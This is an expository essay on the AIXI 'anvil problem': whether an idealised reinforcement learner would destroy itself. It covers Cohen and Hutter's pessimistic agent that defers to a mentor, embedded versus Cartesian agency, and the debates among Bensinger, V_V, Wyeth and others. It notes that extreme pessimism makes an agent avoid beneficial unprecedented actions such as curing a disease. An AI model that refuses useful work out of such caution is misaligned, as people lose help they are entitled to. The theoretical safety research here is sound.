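Cohen and Hutter found a way to make an agent cautious without telling it what to fear. They leave the prior alone and change how the agent uses it. Their pessimistic agent ranks its hypotheses by their current weight and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fixed share $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of these worlds:

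$$\pi^{\beta} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of hypotheses it has kept, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected value of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$.

Suppose that leaving an anvil alone is worth 0.5 under every hypothesis. The agent assigns 60% probability to a world in which dropping it is worth 0.6, 30% to one in which dropping it is worth 1, and 8% to one in which dropping it makes the reward zero forever. The last 2% is spread over many unlikely worlds. AIXI drops the anvil, because the first two worlds alone contribute 0.66 to the expected value of dropping it. An agent with $\beta$ = 0.85 needs only those two worlds to reach 85% probability, and dropping the anvil is worth at least 0.6 in both, so it drops the anvil too. An agent with $\beta$ = 0.95 must also include the third world, where dropping the anvil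 is worth 0, so it leaves the anvil alone.

The safety guarantee covers any event *E* that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. Let $\mu$ be the real world, and let $\mu_E$ be a world that is identical until *E* happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. If *E* has never happened, the two worlds have predicted every percept equally well, so the ratio of their weights hasn't changed. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ is always among the worlds the agent considers. Causing *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or lets its mentor choose. Cohen and Hutter prove that

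$$P\big(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. The only exceptions are steps at which the mentor picks the action.

This is the mechanism of the dogmatic prior, a hypothesis about hell that experience can't refute, but here it works for every sufficiently simple event at once. Nobody has to describe *E* to the agent or even know what *E* is. The designers need a hypothesis class that contains $\mu_E$, and a class like AIXI's contains many such worlds. This removes the main obstacle to Xia's first proposal.

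The agent has to be very pessimistic for this to work. If $\mu_E$ starts with a weight of one in a million, which corresponds to a program of about 20 bits, $\beta$ has to be 0.99999999 to guarantee a 99% chance that the agent never causes *E*. Cohen and Hutter answer that the agent can watch its mentor for a long time first, which raises the weight of the real world. This helps only in part, because the weight of $\mu_E$ rises too, and the ratio between the two weights still depends on how many bits it takes to describe *E*. The agent may therefore fail to consider a catastrophe that has a long description.

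The agent also can't distinguish bad unprecedented events from good ones. Curing a disease is as unprecedented as crushing a processor, and at a high enough $\beta$ the agent will avoid both unless the mentor does them first. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

The mentor prevents this caution from paralysing the agent. At first, a very pessimistic agent can imagine a disaster after every possible action. When all its options have a worst-case value of zero, it lets the mentor choose. It also defers, with some randomness, when the mentor would earn much more under a hypothesis drawn from the agent's beliefs. In the long run, the agent expects at least as much reward as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose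 between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

These results about reward assume that real rewards always stay above some small positive number, so that only the disasters the agent imagines give a reward of exactly zero. The agent would also need far too much computation to run with a large hypothesis class. Still, one of the AIXI specialists who read Bensinger's drafts in 2014 had guessed that a pessimistic AIXI might be easy to control and very capable, though someone would have to push it a bit to get it to do anything. Cohen and Hutter's theorems support the guess about control, and in their setup a mentor does the pushing.

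### Priors from evolution

People don't begin with a universal prior or choose the prior they have. Gunnar_Zarncke, another commenter on Bensinger's dialogue, argued that people can conceive of suicide but it is rare because evolution selected heavily against it and left many physical, mental and social checks. In Gunnar_Zarncke's view, comparable training could do the same for AIXI. Evolution can select against self-destruction even though a dead agent can't learn, because the relatives of the dead survive and their fears spread.

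Engineers could copy this process. They might build 1,000 robots with different universal machines, wait until some have destroyed themselves, and give the survivors' priors to the next generation. No robot would need to learn from its own death. But a robot that never leaves its room would survive better than most, so the engineers would have to select for useful work as well as survival, much as evolution selected for animals that could find food and mates.

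Bensinger points out that this kind of protection depends on what evolution optimised for. The robots' inherited fears would likewise cover the hazards in the engineers' tests, and perhaps no others.

### Where in the world am I?

Reweighting, deletion and pessimism all operate on a list of possible worlds. Bensinger objects that an agent can know every way the world could be and still be unable to consider every way it could be located in that world. If two identical computers are in rooms A and B, a complete physical description of the building includes both, but neither computer can learn from it which room it is in.

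AIXI can handle part of this question because a program that simulates the building must also specify which camera the percepts come from and where AIXI's actions enter the simulated world. One program might use the camera in room A and another the camera in room B, and AIXI revises the weight it gives each as images arrive. Designers could favour programs in which the actions enter inside the processor and have no effect once it breaks. An agent with this prior would leave the anvil alone because it would correctly expect to lose its ability to act if the processor broke.

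The weights determine only how much each world counts in AIXI's average, so no choice of weights gives AIXI the hypothesis that the processor makes its choices. With any weights, AIXI still assumes that its later choices will be the best available and that its stored history is correct.

V_V's program, which accepts one action and then hands control to a simulated agent, comes closer. In that world, damage to the simulated agent does lead to worse choices. But AIXI's actions after the first step have no effect in the program, so it gives AIXI no reason to prefer one of them to another. To guide AIXI throughout its life, the designers would need a separate program for every step at which control might pass to the simulated agent. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so the programs for the first million steps would have an average weight of at most one in a million. The weight of a hypothesis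 in which AIXI keeps control forever doesn't have to be divided in this way.

Bensinger therefore wants a prior that favours simple worlds that happen to contain the agent, together with simple "bridge hypotheses" that specify which physical events in those worlds are the agent's experiences. AIXI instead has one fixed rule, that its percepts are whatever the program outputs. Bensinger admits that his proposal is informal and could have worse flaws. The commenter laofmoonster doubted that it would help, because a bridge between a world and some experiences still doesn't identify either end as the agent itself.

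Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and made the agent part of what the hypotheses describe. In the most extreme version of their model, the agent is just a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Anything that changes those bits changes the agent, so an anvil can destroy it in the model as it would in reality. In their survey of embedded agents, Wyeth and Hutter agree that this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

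## Whether the fault lies in dualism or in all trial-and-error learning

The theorems about traps apply to all learners, so critics may have blamed the wrong feature of AIXI. V_V argued this in 2014, in reply to an essay Bensinger published before his dialogue. Any agent that still has something to learn has an imperfect model of the world. If some of its actions are irreversible, that model can lead it to a fatal one, whether or not the agent can represent itself. One of the AIXI specialists who read Bensinger's drafts agreed. Any learner, including AIXI or a person, may drop the anvil before learning that this is bad.

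Sokoban, a puzzle that came up in a discussion of Yudkowsky's original remark, has the same kind of danger. The player can push crates but not pull them, so a crate pushed into a corner is stuck there and can make the level impossible to finish. Beginners make this mistake even though they aren't confused about their own brains.

### Ignorance and bias

Bensinger's main answer to this argument is in a reply to Peterdjones, the commenter who defended imperfect pain. Bensinger distinguishes errors caused by too little data from errors caused by a bad prior. Nobody can build an agent that starts out knowing everything, so he considers it trivial to criticise AIXI for ignorance. But AIXI is supposed to be a universal standard for learning because it errs only when its data are inadequate, and he thinks its prior also causes errors. He told another commenter that even with unlimited computing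 power and any amount of representative data, AIXI could never predict how an injury or a drug would affect its mind, as people roughly can. The distinction matters to him because designers might be able to eliminate bias completely, which they can't do with ignorance.

To illustrate ignorance, he mentions AIMU, a version of the agent that knows its true environment from the start. This example also supports V_V's argument. AIMU is as much a dualist as AIXI, but if all reward ends when the anvil lands, AIMU knows this and leaves the anvil alone. A dualist can therefore know enough about the anvil to make this decision.

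No living agent, Cartesian or embedded, has data about what follows its own destruction, so unlimited data would not give AIXI that knowledge. Bensinger told V_V that people avoid death without having experienced it because they watch others die and generalise to themselves. V_V replied that people are born with a concept of being dead and an assumption that it is bad, and use experience only to learn what can kill them.

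These two accounts are more similar than they sound. You can generalise from other people's deaths to your own only if your prior already treats you as the same kind of thing as other people. Bias and ignorance are therefore hard to separate in the anvil case, since only a prior can make up for the missing data. Cyan asked Bensinger how he came to know that he has a body. If he learned it from evidence, AIXI can look at the same evidence, but if he inherited it, AIXI's problem may be that it has no ancestors to inherit it from.

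### Two robots with the same data

Suppose two robots have the same body and history, and both aim to maximise reward. One runs ordinary AIXI. The other is embedded, so its hypotheses include the processor that makes its choices, and it uses those hypotheses to predict its later choices. As in the cliff example, each robot's future is worth 50 if it leaves an anvil alone.

At first, neither robot has seen anything heavy fall. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that dropping the anvil brings a reward of 1 at every later step, a 1% chance that it ends all reward, and a 94% chance that it changes nothing. Dropping the anvil is worth 5 + 0 + 47 = 52, compared with 50 for not dropping it, so both drop it. The embedded robot knows that it has a processor, but this doesn't help it predict what the anvil will do. V_V is right about this case.

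Now suppose that both robots have watched anvils crush 20 similar computers, all of which stopped working. The embedded robot treats its own computer as the twenty-first. Using Laplace's rule, it estimates a 21/22 chance, or about 95%, that its computer would stop working too. Even if it would receive the highest possible reward in the other 5% of cases, dropping the anvil would be worth only about 4.5.

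The Cartesian robot's expectations depend on how much weight its prior gives to an exception for its own computer. If the weight is 60% and the robot would get the highest reward, 100, under the exception, it expects a reward of 60 from dropping the anvil and drops it. If the weight is 5%, it expects a reward of 5 and leaves the anvil alone. The robots may therefore act differently, but any two agents that expect the same total reward from every plan will choose the same plan, whatever else they believe about themselves.

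The Cartesian and embedded robots must act differently in the earlier example, where a magnet swaps "left" and "right" inside the processor. The Cartesian robot accepts the bonus for working beside the magnet because it plans to choose the correct bin. The embedded robot declines because it predicts that it will choose the wrong one.

A million more trials would not change the Cartesian robot's mind, and the experience may make it more reckless. Before its first day beside the magnet, the robot might suspect that its arm would not follow its commands there. But its log and its camera then agree at every step, which is evidence that the arm does follow them. After enough days like this, the robot would probably accept the same bonus for having the magnet permanently glued to its processor, and it would never recover its judgement.

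V_V's argument doesn't explain this mistake, because the robot can make it repeatedly and survive. Bensinger's claim that data can't fix AIXI is therefore much stronger for the magnet than for the anvil. V_V partly anticipated this by naming self-modification as the one issue where the difference between Cartesian and embedded agents might matter. Dualism alone doesn't produce the mistake either, because hardened AIXI, which recomputes its past choices instead of relying on the log, is still a dualist and can learn what the magnet does.

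### What counts as success

Some of the disagreement persists because the two sides want different things from the agent. Xia thinks designers should be able to fix AIXI's behaviour without editing its beliefs. Similarly, Cyan thinks all an AI needs to know about dying is that it would no longer be able to learn or act. Cyan knows the same about their own death, even though they can't imagine what it is like not to exist.

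Bensinger wants an AI to have correct beliefs. He answered Cyan that people build an AI to improve the world outside it, so its beliefs should describe a world that might not contain it. He allows that "the very best Cartesians might avoid destroying themselves", but rejects them because they would be bad at improving themselves. He argues that if AIXI ran on an immortal computer outside our universe and built machines to work in our universe, it would soon learn not to build Cartesian ones.

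V_V pointed out that designers don't want an agent that can never destroy itself. An AI might have to crash its spaceship into an asteroid to save the Earth. An agent that seeks only its own reward, and expects none after death, would not do this while it had anything left to gain. The commenter jimrandomh thought the main fault here was defining the agent's goal by what it senses, and argued that if the goal were about the world, the agent could find itself in its model of the world and the problem of self-modelling would vanish. Another commenter, Houshalter, doubted that anyone knew how to begin writing a program that could find itself in such a model.

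The parties also disagree about how much help the agent may have while it learns, and about whether to judge an ideal agent or one that somebody could build.

| Party | Standard of success | Help during learning | Agent judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Safe behaviour | None considered | AIXI and its computable version, AIXItl |
| Bensinger | Correct beliefs about itself | Needing a lot of it is a defect | The ideal, as a guide to real designs |
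| V_V | Safe behaviour | Innate knowledge and tutoring | Any learner |
| Peterdjones | An acceptable accident rate | Pain | A robot whose loss costs only money |
| The AIXI specialist | Safe behaviour | Teaching, as for a child | Ideal AIXI |
| Wyeth | Safe behaviour | Some early guidance from engineers | A modified AIXI and good approximations to it |
| *Embedded Agency* | Understanding how an embedded agent could reason | Not at issue | An ideal that is part of its world |

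If a well-trained AIXI went a century without dropping an anvil on itself, Peterdjones would be completely satisfied. Bensinger could accept every fact about that century and still say that the agent was wrong about its own nature.

### Who has to prove what

Wyeth's main complaint, made in a reply to an old comment by Yudkowsky, was that he had never seen anyone argue the anvil problem very rigorously. We can't assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself, but this doesn't prove that it would destroy itself. He suggested that an approximation of AIXI might even work out that a certain computer was running something like AIXI and seeking the same reward, which would give it a reason to defend that computer. He also conceded that AIXI's picture of itself is philosophically wrong, so it is reasonable to expect some defective behaviour.

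He originally presented his 2025 essay as a set of rebuttals to almost all criticisms of AIXI. He later called that description a drastic overstatement, and now considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but not formal enough.

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia puts the burden of proof on the critics in another way: "If it's impossible to do better, it's not much of a flaw." Bensinger's character answers that people don't drop anvils on their own heads, so it is reasonable to expect that an agent could do better. He is right to call people's ability to reason about themselves as part of nature "one way of explaining" their caution, because people also have pain, parents and inherited fears. Their survival shows that some learners can avoid anvils, but not which of these advantages AIXI most needs.

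Who bears the burden of proof depends on the claim. Yudkowsky said that AIXI *will* drop an anvil on itself, and nobody has proved this. But AIXI's supporters have also made strong claims. In his notes, Bensinger quotes a 2005 book in which Hutter said he believed that AIXI is the most intelligent system possible that isn't designed for a particular environment. Hutter's theorems assume that nothing in the environment can interfere with the agent's policy. The magnet therefore shows that they can't simply be applied to a physical machine, though it doesn't refute them. A critic can make this point without proving that AIXI will drop an anvil on itself.

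### The exchange from 2008 to 2026

Yudkowsky had already raised both problems, dualism and trial-and-error learning, in a March 2008 comment. He argued that AIXI can't conceive of an outside event changing its own computation, and that its mathematics assumes the agent will always have a chance to win back whatever it loses. The second claim isn't quite right, because AIXI's definition contains no such assumption, although some theorems about its performance need one.

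A reply in the same thread pointed out that one can run AIXItl in a world with permanent losses and give up only the guarantees. It also proposed letting the agent learn physics before it has full use of its arms, and giving it a prior under which all reward ends if certain parts of the world are not preserved. Later defenders developed both ideas.

Bensinger's first 2014 essay presented three symptoms of dualism in AIXI: it seems to believe that it is immortal, it cares only about its own percepts, and it doesn't try to improve its hardware. He admitted there that a Cartesian agent need not be bad at preserving itself, and that an agent can be bad at this without being Cartesian. This makes the anvil problem weak evidence that dualism is at fault. In the dialogue of 18 March 2014, he tried to show that the obvious patches don't remove the symptoms.

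In responding to the first essay, the specialist who made the any-learner argument also made a point that resembles Wyeth's later theorem. Suppose that after step 718 something in the world gives action 1 the effect of action 2. The specialist argued that this is simply another environment. AIXI believes that it took action 1 and sees the wrong arm move, so it can learn what has changed. Bensinger's dialogue assumes instead that damage can corrupt AIXI's memories without AIXI ever suspecting it. The two men were apparently describing different agents, since the specialist's reliably knows which action it chose and Bensinger's may not.

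In 2016, Martin and colleagues formally defined death as the end of an agent's percepts, which doesn't cover damage to its reasoning. Three years later, *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, put the dispute in a wider setting by treating naturalized induction, the problem of fitting the agent's model of itself into its model of the world, as one of many open problems. The paper objects that AIXI defines rationality only by making the agent much bigger than the world it learns about. Demski and Garrabrant don't object to the amount of computation AIXI requires. They compare themselves to computer scientists who study a model nobody will run because it helps them understand things people will run.

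The survey also describes a problem that agents can have *because* they know themselves. An agent that knows its own source code can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $10 by default. If there were a proof that "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing," the agent would find it and take the $5. The statement would then be true, because in logic an "if" sentence is true when its condition is false. So the agent can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the statement is provable. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

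AIXI would take the $10 because it treats its actions as free choices and never tries to prove what they will be. An agent that escapes dualism can therefore become worse at a very easy decision.

In 2024, Wyeth and Hutter traced their disagreement about the anvil to AIXI's off-policy behaviour, which AIXI's definition leaves open, so neither had been wrong. This narrowed their dispute, but both want to build on AIXI, and it did not resolve the objections of critics who want a different foundation.

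When Wyeth and Hutter released their paper on embeddedness failures in May 2025, Wyeth said he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and hadn't found one. The paper's theorems are about prediction and don't prove this either. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that Hutter was justified in starting with a dualist agent, because it is so hard to prove anything about an agent that predicts its own actions.

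Hutter, who invented AIXI, co-authored *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* in November 2025. The paper treats dualism as something to correct, calling the embedded view "not only a conceptual correction but also a practical one". The practical benefit it describes is cooperation between similar agents, so the paper is not a concession that AIXI would destroy itself.

A brief search found no replies to this work from the critics in 2025 or 2026. In February 2026, LessWrong's index page for the subject, also called *Embedded Agency*, still showed no comments on Wyeth's July essay.

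### What the replacements offer

Reflective AIXI, the version with an imaginary oracle, removes one obstacle to self-knowledge, because its hypotheses can include worlds that contain such an agent. Wyeth and Hutter add that a program can approximate one suitable oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, which is more than anyone has shown for AIXI. However, there is no standard oracle, so designers must choose one, much as they must choose a universal machine. The results Wyeth and Hutter credit to the approach concern learning and computability, not survival. An agent that can describe its own destruction still needs a prior that makes it expect destruction at the right moments.

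Orseau and Ring's theory of space-time embedded intelligence goes further because it can represent an anvil destroying the agent. Someone comparing possible agents can then count this as a loss. But *Embedded Agency* objects that the theory measures an agent's intelligence by imagining a superintelligent designer outside reality who chooses which agent to put in it. This designer knows not to choose an agent that drops anvils on itself. The theory doesn't explain how an agent inside reality could learn to avoid doing so.

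The third replacement is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy published in November 2021 as a formal theory of naturalized induction. Bensinger uses the same term for what he wants in place of AIXI's method of learning, so Kosoy's theory is the most direct answer to his request. Wyeth and Hutter leave it out of their comparison because it departs too far from AIXI. As with the other two replacements, representing the agent better would not be enough to prevent a fatal first mistake.

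### Testing the anvil problem

Experiments could settle part of the dispute. In the 2014 discussion beneath Bensinger's dialogue, the commenter Shmi asked for a toy model with something like AIXItl running inside a very simple universe. One candidate was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules and can in principle form any computer. Another commenter, V_V, compared programming there to designing a race car by placing every atom. A third, Nornagest, thought software could do the tedious work, although the grid would be impractically huge.

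TimFreeman proposed giving the agent a short, fixed list of hypotheses, which would make the model very small. Houshalter suggested a world like Core War, a game in which programs share one computer's memory and try to overwrite each other, and predicted that AIXI would kill itself fairly quickly. Nobody in the discussion reported running any of these tests. Cohen and colleagues later ran an experiment with fatal traps, but they did not test AIXI, and the traps did not damage the agents' hardware.

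A short list of hypotheses would make a poor test because the result would depend almost entirely on the weights the experimenter gave them. Core War is better because the agent's actions can change the memory that holds its own code. A quick death there would still prove little by itself, since V_V expects any ignorant learner to risk one. The experimenter would need to give an embedded agent and a Cartesian one the same data, and include damage that both can survive, as with the magnet. If only the Cartesian agent kept choosing to take that damage after thousands of trials, Bensinger would have evidence that the fault is not just a lack of experience.
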